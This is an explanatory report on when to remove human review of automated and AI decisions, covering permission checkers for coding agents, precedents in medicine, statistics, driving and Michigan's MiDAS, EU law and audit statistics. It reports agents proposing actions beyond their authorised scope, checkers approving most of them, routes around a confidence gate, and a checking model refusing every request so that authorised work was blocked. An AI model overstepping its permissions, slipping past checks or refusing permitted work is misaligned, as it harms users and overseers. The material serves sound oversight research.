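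Ji and colleagues warn against applying the 81% to ordinary use, because they chose tasks where permission was unclear and used simulated systems. A language model also labelled the actions, although it disagreed with a human annotator on only 6 of 50 checked labels. The test is better evidence of a gap in coverage, because that gap does not depend on how typical the tasks are. The gap remained in October, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026) noted that permitted file operations inside the working folder skipped the classifier.

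A confidence gate can have the same gap. Suppose the retailer's gate scores refund payments, but the agent can also trigger an unscored refund by marking an order as returned, because the shop's software then pays the customer automatically.

### Stating the scope

A classifier may have a high miss rate on ambiguous requests because it judges badly or because its input lacks the information it needs. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in November on then-current versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent.

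Each product ran the 128 AmPermBench tasks and 244 prompt-injection cases. The researchers recorded every proposed action and the checker's decision, then labeled the actions using the answer key. On the AmPermBench tasks, the agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and the checkers approved 54% of them in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex.

The researchers then resubmitted the recorded actions without carrying them out, changing one condition at a time. In the main comparison, they added a sentence to the user's request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch.

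| Product and checking model | Actions outside scope | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen 3.7 Max | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Misses and false blocks both fell, which a stricter or looser classifier could not have achieved. The reason is that 132 of the 143 labels depended on rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not mention ownership. A user approving each action would have known whose files they meant, so a person can have an advantage that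 no classifier can match from the text alone.

The results for Claude Code are also noisy. The same 24 actions produced 13 misses in the original run, then 10 and 16 in two repeats that used the original request.

Stronger models did not solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. They fell from 10 to 1 of 24 for Claude Code, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 authorised actions from the prompt-injection cases, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

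Giving the checker more facts helped only once the rules were clear. Yang and colleagues ran a common procedure with nine models. The miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when the checker could also read the results of earlier commands. Stating the scope cut the rate to 9%, and adding those results cut it to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, so a checker that knows the rule "only the user's own jobs" still has to find out whose job it is. Similarly, to check a refund, it needs to know both the returns deadline and the delivery date.

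Codex rates authorisation and risk separately, and it sometimes approved actions that it had rated low on authorisation. When the scope was stated, it blocked all 46 actions that it rated low on authorisation and high on risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated low on authorisation and medium on risk. Its explanations mostly cited limited or reversible effects. Whether these approvals were errors depends on the operator's policy, which has to specify whether a small unauthorised action may go ahead.

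The agents also behaved better when the scope was stated. They reran the 128 tasks this way, and none of the 384 runs contained an action outside the scope. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% per run, or higher if similar tasks tend to fail together.

The scope statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would have to write their own, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken ones. The study gives the retailer a reason to fix its refund policy before adjusting the threshold. If the policy does not specify whether someone who received a coffee machine as a gift may claim a refund, a better model or a better-calibrated score cannot supply the missing rule.

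### From a test result to failures in use

Hard cases are most useful for finding and repairing weaknesses. Anthropic strengthened its classifier after outside testers reported failures. On held-out cases, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the cases in that exercise, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

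Evidence from chatbots suggests that hard cases are poor at predicting even whether a problem will become more or less common. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast misbehaviour in successive OpenAI models in two ways. They used hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and they replayed recent ordinary conversations and let the new model write the next reply. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the hard prompts got the direction right in 7 of 13 comparisons, while forecasts from the replayed conversations got it right in 12 of 13.

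Replay works less well for rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that replay's estimates were off by a median factor of 1.5, but replay could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. It also predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, when the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI therefore uses replay alongside targeted tests. The retailer could likewise replay last month's claims to estimate how often the agent makes common errors, and construct test cases for the rare ones.

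Extrapolation may help tests cover somewhat rarer failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then measures how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test set gets larger. The method uses 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 100,000, and it can work even if no test query has yet caused a failure. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that the forecast may be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set. No forecasting method can fix this if the scores on common inputs carry little information about the rare kind.

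A constructed set also has an arbitrary mix of cases. Suppose the retailer tests its gate on 100 wrong decisions about claims with forged photographs and 100 about other claims. If 24 of the first group and 4 of the second score above the threshold, the overall miss rate is 14%. Now suppose the agent's 1,000 wrong decisions in a real month include 100 about forged photographs and 900 about other claims. At the same miss rates for each group, the gate lets through 24 + 36 = 60 errors, an overall miss rate of 6%.

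If fraudsters then send enough forgeries to raise the first group from 100 to 400, unreviewed errors rise to 132, about 1.1% of the auto-advanced claims, which is above the retailer's limit. The miss rate for each group stays the same, so repeating the test would not reveal the change. To detect it, the retailer has to find out how many forged photographs its actual claims contain.

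## Fields that have removed human review, and the evidence they required

Organisations in medicine, official statistics and transport have let automated systems act without human review, after testing them in ways the retailer could partly copy. Michigan's unemployment agency also let an automated system make fraud accusations without review, apparently without such testing, and later had to reverse about 44,000 of them.

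### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina and can cause blindness, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. The program IDx-DR analyzes photographs of the retina in a primary care office and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease. No doctor checks the photographs. If the result is positive, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If it is negative, the usual advice is to return in a year.

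*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the program's approval. The researchers set two targets beforehand, after discussing them with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The program had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity). The researchers froze the software before enrolling 900 patients at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

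The right answers came from elsewhere. Certified photographers took a second set of pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. For the 819 patients with complete results, the counts were as follows:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program reported disease | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Program reported none | 25 | 556 | 581 |
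| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, so the program met both targets. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, however, so the true value could be a few points below the 85% target. The lower limit for specificity was 88.3%, well above its target.

The patients in the second row of the table correspond to the retailer's auto-advanced claims, since they go home without seeing a specialist. Of these 581 patients, 25 (4.3%) had the disease. The trial had recruited extra patients at high risk, and the disease was less common among the others, so adjusting for this would lower the figure to about 3%. The missed cases were also mostly milder. The program caught 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was judged from the photographs to be in danger.

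Human specialists set a low standard for comparison. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Many patients who took the program's test would otherwise not have been examined.

An almost identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity on laboratory images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced staff taking the photographs and partly to a stricter reference standard that showed more of the eye. A retailer that tests its agent only on tidy, well-photographed claims can expect a similar drop.

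The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Later field results depend heavily on how doctors define the disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review, describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' images by two sets of criteria. The program's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other. For sight-threatening disease it was 62–64%, far below the trial's result. A negative result was still right at least 97% of the time, because few of these patients had the disease.

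The program is now called LumineticsCore. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it. The maker also accepts legal liability for the program's errors by contract, which is unusual and gives the company a reason to care about errors that no doctor will see.

### Coding injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a confidence threshold since its 2014 survey of workplace injuries. Employers describe each injury in their own words, and the bureau converts the text into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, and the objects involved. People used to assign all of these codes. Now a model proposes each one, and the bureau accepts it if the model's confidence exceeds a level set in advance, according to the bureau's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness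 Data*.

According to slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, staff tested different confidence thresholds. For each one, they used the model's code wherever its confidence was above the threshold and the human code everywhere else, then compared the mixture with a gold standard, a set of cases with trusted codes. They chose the threshold that produced the best overall quality.

Unlike the calibration tests described earlier, this procedure tests people and machine together. It also measures the agent against people rather than a fixed standard. Suppose the retailer's clerks, working alone, would get 8% of the claims scored at 0.95 wrong, while the agent gets 6% wrong. The bureau's method would automate those claims, even though errors would cost $24 per claim. Automation would be cheaper than using the clerks, but a retailer using only this method might never notice that both options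 were bad.

People made many errors in this work. *Bayesian decision support for coding occupational injury data* puts the accuracy of the original codes in a sample from the 2011 survey between 73% and 86.8%. It estimates that the system it describes, which was not the bureau's, could reach 86.5% if trained coders reviewed only 26% of cases. A paper from the bureau, *Deep neural networks*, reports that earlier research had found automatic coding "at near or better than human accuracy", but adds that the software still made many errors.

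The bureau began with one type of code and added the others over five years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the share of each type that the model assigned, which is the gate's coverage:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Body part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
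| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 0% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 91% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 79% | 81% |

Coverage has fallen twice. In 2020, staff hand-coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because the model's training data had no cases of the illness. They didn't rely on the confidence score to detect the change. After they added COVID-19 cases to the training data, coverage rose above its old level. Coverage fell again in 2023, when the bureau adopted a new version of its injury codes and some of the old training examples didn't convert cleanly. The model assigned 81% of codes that year, the latest published figure.

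Another recommendation in the slides is to hold back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. The stakes are much lower than in the refund example, because a miscoded fracture slightly alters a national statistic and no worker loses money. The bureau's experience is good evidence that a confidence threshold can work for a decade with careful maintenance, but weaker evidence about decisions where each error harms someone.

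### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 the health technology company Doctronic began a pilot in Utah in which its AI handles prescription renewal requests. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The AI then either recommends a renewal of up to 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may renew 191 common drugs, none of them controlled substances, but it may not start or change a treatment.

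Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement is less demanding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients in total, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
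2. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The difference between 250 in total and 250 per class is large. The drug list covers at least nine classes and includes both vitamins and blood thinners. If 250 patients with one renewal each were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would get about 28. Even if none of the 28 were wrong, the upper confidence bound on that class's error rate would be about 10%, compared with 1.2% if none of 250 were wrong.

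The agreement lists the measures that Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase starts. Without a number, officials will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

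Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overly cautious.

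The 97% agreement rate is probably too high. Only disputed renewals went to a second doctor, so the second opinion could only raise the rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own judgement, which can cause automation bias. The state has since begun an independent review.

If the remaining 3% were all real errors, the error rate would be three times the retailer's limit, and these decisions matter more than refunds. But many may only be cases where a careful doctor would have asked another question. The American College of Physicians objects more broadly that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently.

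About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also said outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Doctors were authorising every renewal at the time, so the absence of reported incidents reflects the AI's decisions combined with doctors' review.

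In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that they had heard about the agreement only afterwards. The state refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing everything. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase. By October, Utah also had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Utah therefore expanded its programme before the first pilot had produced any evidence about unreviewed renewals.

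### Taking the safety driver out of the car

Waymo tested its cars for years with safety drivers on board. It could not wait until the cars had driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers, so it had to predict how safe they would be without safety drivers.

One of Waymo's test methods puts the car in urgent situations caused by someone else, such as another driver suddenly turning across its path. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo selected and ran these tests before starting driverless service in Phoenix and San Francisco. The standard was a computer model of a sober driver who always watches the road, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo reported in 2022 that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes, its software avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver avoided 62.5%.

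Waymo had run a driverless service for years before it published the twelve acceptance criteria it uses to decide whether its software is ready for a new setting (Waymo, 2025). The criteria cover the software's performance, known risks and the monitoring meant to catch new ones. Waymo argues that no single measure could establish safety (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, 2025). This is sensible, but it leaves more room for judgment than IDx-DR's two numbers, and Waymo itself decides whether it has met the criteria.

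Waymo removed its safety drivers gradually. It was already offering driverless rides to the public around Chandler, Arizona, when it took the safety drivers out of cars in San Francisco in March 2022. *Waymo commences unsupervised operations in San Francisco* (Butcher, 2022) reports that those cars carried only employees at first. When a car's software cannot determine how to proceed, it can still request guidance from a remote employee, which is somewhat like sending a low-scoring claim to a clerk.

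Crash data came afterwards. In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2024) cites a December 2023 comparison covering 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's researchers found 0.41 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 2.78 for human drivers in the same areas. Over that distance, this means about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20. The 95% confidence interval for the 3 crashes extends only to about 9, so the difference was unlikely to be luck. The data provided almost no evidence about deaths.

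A second comparison, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo employees carried out both studies, and the results depend on how they adjusted for minor crashes that human drivers don't report to the police. An error in that adjustment would matter less for serious crashes, which people usually report.

A good average can hide a specific weakness, as it can in a calibration set. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses when children might have been crossing. People outside the company, including a school district with cameras on its buses, had noticed the violations. In an undated letter to the regulator, Waymo reported more than 450,000 driverless trips a week in four states. At that volume, a rare fault can recur many times before anyone repairs it.

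### Accusing people of fraud in Michigan

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided claims for unemployment benefits and looked for fraud. People it had accused of fraud described the process in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*. When the system found a discrepancy, such as income that a claimant and an employer had reported differently, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could find fraud by default. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits.

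Failing to answer is poor evidence of fraud, yet FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This is the error rate among the reviewed accusations, not among all the claims MiDAS processed, but the accusations were the decisions that needed checking.

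A wider review covered more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The engineer and writer Robert Charette broke this total down in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The findings were wrong in 85% of the cases the computer had decided alone and in 44% of those where staff had taken some part. Human involvement did not guarantee a sound decision. It evidently helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

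The agency appears to have had no measured error rate for these findings while MiDAS was making them. Staff could easily have estimated one by checking 20 findings by hand before sending any notices. They could have expected about 19 to be wrong, which would have been enough to show that the system wasn't ready, even without a confidence bound or calibrated score.

Appeals should have revealed the problem, but the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had often failed to notify people properly in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of the appeals that people did bring. A low number of appeals could therefore have made the system look accurate.

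The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that from autumn 2015 employees would double-check the findings of its MiDAS system. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. In December 2023 the agency announced in *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) that it would replace its "antiquated" technology, evidently including MiDAS.

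### What separates the cases

| | Bar fixed in advance | Independent reference standard | Narrow scope | Staged release | Route for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Yes, two numerical targets | Yes, an outside reading centre | One disease, undiagnosed adults | No, a trial and then full approval | Specialist checks positives; a missed patient waits for the next test |
| Injury coding | A preset threshold, chosen for best overall quality | Yes, a gold standard | Six codes in one survey | Yes, over five years | Held-back sample; hand coding of new kinds of case |
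| Utah renewals | Measures named, no pass marks | Not at first; outside review begun | 191 drugs, renewals only | Yes, three phases | Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor |
| Waymo | Twelve criteria, judged by Waymo | Partly, human crash data | Approved areas | Yes, city by city | Remote help, recalls and software updates |
| MiDAS | None apparent | None until the later reviews | Fraud findings across the state | None apparent | Appeals, which poor notice often prevented |

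A project needs both a bar fixed in advance and an independent reference standard, because they serve different purposes. Utah has careful stages and a narrow list of drugs, but it won't know what its 91% means until someone other than Doctronic's doctors judges the renewals. IDx-DR had a firm bar and an excellent reference standard, yet its results in the Netherlands changed greatly when doctors used a different boundary between mild and serious disease. The retailer therefore needs to define a wrong refund in writing before anyone measures how often the agent makes one.

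Staged release matters most where testing can't reproduce real use. It let Waymo collect evidence it could not have had beforehand while exposing few people to mistakes. It matters less when a trial already resembles ordinary practice, as IDx-DR's did. Stages only help if somebody measures errors at each one and is willing to stop the release. Michigan could have released MiDAS one county at a time and still harmed people in every county if nobody had checked the system's findings.

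It also matters which kind of error goes unreviewed. IDx-DR refers the patients it flags to a specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. Accusations from MiDAS took effect immediately, and innocent people had to prove their case. The retailer could let the agent pay high-scoring claims without review while clerks keep checking refusals, at least until it knows how often refusals are wrong. The retailer would then mostly be risking its own money, which it is entitled to do, though it would also need to watch for fraud.

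Of these cases, only the Bureau of Labor Statistics used a confidence threshold, and it compared the resulting codes with a gold standard rather than relying on the model's confidence. In the other cases, any argument for removing review rested on measured outcomes of the whole system. These precedents support a threshold whose results operators have checked, but not one justified only by good calibration.

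### Where the law requires a person

Strong statistical evidence is not always enough to remove human review, because the law may also restrict automated decisions. Utah had to waive some of its licensing rules before an AI could authorise renewals. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies regardless of the system's error rate.

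The article allows a company to automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. So the law often permits automation without prior human review, provided that people have an effective way to get decisions corrected afterwards.

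A company can't avoid the rule by adding a nominal reviewer. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who approves a page of refusals at a glance would probably not qualify. Measured catch rates could become legally relevant, because a company whose clerks almost never overturn the agent's decisions will struggle to argue that the clerks decide anything.

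The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. In this case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low.

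The court was concerned that if only the bank's final step counted, the customer could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the agency, which did. The ruling concerns a score that one company supplies to another, so it doesn't directly cover a retailer that scores its own claims. But it would be relevant if the retailer bought fraud scores from an outside firm and its clerks refused nearly everyone who scored badly.

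Whether refusing a refund falls under Article 22 depends on the circumstances. A refusal arguably has legal effects if consumer law entitles the customer to the money, and a $2,000 refund for a television matters more to most people than a $40 refund for a mug. A customer whose claim is paid in full has little to object to. A cautious retailer with European customers would therefore again have reason to let the agent pay claims but not refuse them.

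Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to build systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

A person who monitors a stream of automated decisions and can halt it may satisfy Article 14, which doesn't generally require someone to approve each decision. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, migration and border work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

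The high-risk category includes AI that evaluates creditworthiness, selects job applicants or decides eligibility for public benefits, so a system like MiDAS would fall within it. An ordinary refund agent probably would not. The rules for these uses were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The postponement doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018.

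## Audits after human review has ended

When clerks stop reviewing claims, the retailer saves their wages but no longer learns from their rulings whether the agent was right. Suppose a better agent now scores every claim above the threshold, so all 20,000 claims a month auto-advance. The calibration test that justified this used older claims, and the retailer can't tell from daily operations whether its result still holds.

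### Why complaints give a biased count

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a small-loans company with the same difficulty. The company had repayment records for the loans its officers approved, so it could check the cases where its AI would have refused them. It couldn't check the loans that officers refused and the AI would have made. If those were 10% of applications, the extra defaults could be anywhere from zero to 10% of applications.

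Statistical adjustment doesn't fully solve this if the officers knew things the records leave out. In that case, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results. An exact estimate requires assuming that, among cases with the same recorded facts, having a label is unrelated to the outcome, and that every kind of case has some chance of getting one. The agent's own confidence can't replace the labels either, because nobody can assess its accuracy on the unlabelled cases (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018).

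The retailer still hears about some errors through complaints, but customers report some kinds far more often than others. Suppose 40% of customers who are wrongly refused a refund complain, and 2% of those who wrongly receive one report it. Suppose also that the agent gets worse between January and June, mostly by paying more false claims.

| | Honest claims refused | False claims paid | True error rate | Errors reported | Error rate judged by complaints |
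|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 100 | 1.0% | 42 | 0.21% |
| June | 20 | 280 | 1.5% | 14 | 0.07% |

The true error rate rises by half while complaints fall by two thirds. A manager who watched only complaints would conclude that the agent had improved.

### A random audit sample

The remedy is for the retailer to draw a random audit sample of auto-advanced decisions and have people check them afterwards. Because the claims to be labeled are selected at random, both assumptions behind an exact estimate hold by design.

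If the auditors find no errors, the failure-free bound gives the highest error rate that the sample leaves open at 95% confidence.

| Claims checked, no errors found | Cost at $4 each | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $800 | 1.5% |
| 299 | $1,196 | 1.0% |
| 598 | $2,392 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | $11,980 | 0.1% |

Even the largest of these samples costs much less than the $80,000 a month for full review. But finding no errors in 200 checks doesn't show that the agent meets the retailer's 1% limit.

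The number of decisions checked matters much more than the percentage checked when estimating an error rate. If Doctronic's AI handled 1,000 prescription renewals a month, the 5% sample that its agreement with Utah allows in the final phase would be 50 renewals. Even if reviewers found no errors in those 50, the true error rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

If the retailer's true error rate rises to 1%, 200 checks have about an 87% chance of finding at least one error, but they also have a 63% chance at an acceptable rate of 0.5%. A retailer that restored human review after any error would therefore soon restore it even if the error rate was still acceptable. Waiting for four errors in a month reduces false alarms at the 0.5% rate to about 2% of months, but an error rate of 2% would then trigger review in only 57% of months. The retailer has to combine samples of 200 from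 several months to distinguish such rates reliably.

An audit also stops almost none of the agent's errors. If reviewers check a random sample of 200 claims out of 20,000, each wrong refund has a 1% chance of being checked.

### Sampling severe and borderline claims more heavily

A simple random sample consists mostly of easy cases. Jarmak gives an example in which 95% of an agent's work is routine, 3% is borderline and 2% is defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one of them would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Checking 40 cases of each kind measures the detection rate much more precisely, but the sample no longer matches the real mix of work, so Jarmak weights the results to correct for this.

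Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's monthly claims are expensive or score just above the threshold, and the other 19,000 are ordinary. Auditors check 100 from each group and find five errors in the first and one in the second. The raw error rate is 6/200, or 3%. But each audited claim in the first group stands for 10 claims and each one in the second for 190, so the estimate is

(5 × 10 + 1 × 190) / 20,000 = 1.2%.

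The weights remove the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. Without the single error among the ordinary claims, it would be 0.25%. Sampling suspect claims heavily makes the overall rate more precise only if most of the errors are among them. If many of the errors are among the ordinary claims, the retailer needs to check more of those.

The method also works when claims have different chances of selection. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu et al., 2023) uses it to estimate what fraction of a company's recorded money is misstated. One strategy in the paper selects transactions in proportion to their value, so a $2,000 television would be 50 times as likely to be selected as a $40 mug. Another also uses an AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong. Dividing by each transaction's chance of selection keeps the estimate valid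 even if the guesses are bad, although it then takes more checks to get a precise estimate.

Every claim must have some chance of being audited. If the retailer never audits mug refunds because they are cheap, its audits will not detect fraudsters who start claiming for thousands of mugs, however the results are weighted.

### Checking the results every week

A manager who receives audit results will probably check them each week and act when they look bad. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for these repeated checks. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned check, and each further check adds another chance of missing it.

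Medical researchers worked out the effect decades ago, because they wanted to stop trials early when one treatment was clearly better. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false finding when two treatments are equally good and the researchers test at the 5% level each time:

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
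| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks, the chance of a false positive reaches 100%. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reproduces the problem in simulated surveys with no real effect. Checking results from ordinary methods after every 10 respondents greatly raised the false positive rate, while a method designed for repeated checking kept it below 5%.

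That method belongs to a family based on confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, show that this guarantee holds whatever rule the analyst uses for stopping. Their intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but can be kept less than twice as wide. Adobe uses the technique in a commercial service for testing changes to websites, according to Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*.

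Shekhar and colleagues build their sequences from imaginary bets. In a simple version, the retailer starts with $1 of play money and bets that the error rate is above 1%. Each wrong decision in the audit doubles the money, and each correct one multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%. If the true rate is 1% or less, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The retailer can therefore check the total after every claim and raise an alarm if it reaches $20. To get a confidence sequence, the retailer makes a similar bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates whose bets have not reached $20.

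The average wait for an alarm depends heavily on how bad the agent has become:

| True error rate | Audited claims before the alarm | At 200 checks a month | At 1,000 checks a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 8,100 | over 3 years | 8 months |
| 2% | about 830 | 4 months | 25 days |
| 5% | about 130 | 20 days | 4 days |

Other multipliers would detect a 1.5% error rate sooner, but small increases are slow to detect with any method. At a 2% error rate, errors cost $160,000 a month, twice the cost of reviewing every claim. Raising the audit from 200 to 1,000 claims costs another $3,200 a month and triggers the alarm about three months earlier, so the larger sample is easily worth it.

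A long period with few errors can delay the alarm. After a year of 200 checks a month at an error rate of 0.5%, the play money is almost gone, and a rise to 2% would take about 4,900 further checks to detect instead of 830. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes starting new tests repeatedly and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee. If the retailer starts a test every month at the 5% level, there will eventually be a false alarm, but the average wait for the first is at least 20 months.

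### Using a second model to stretch the audit

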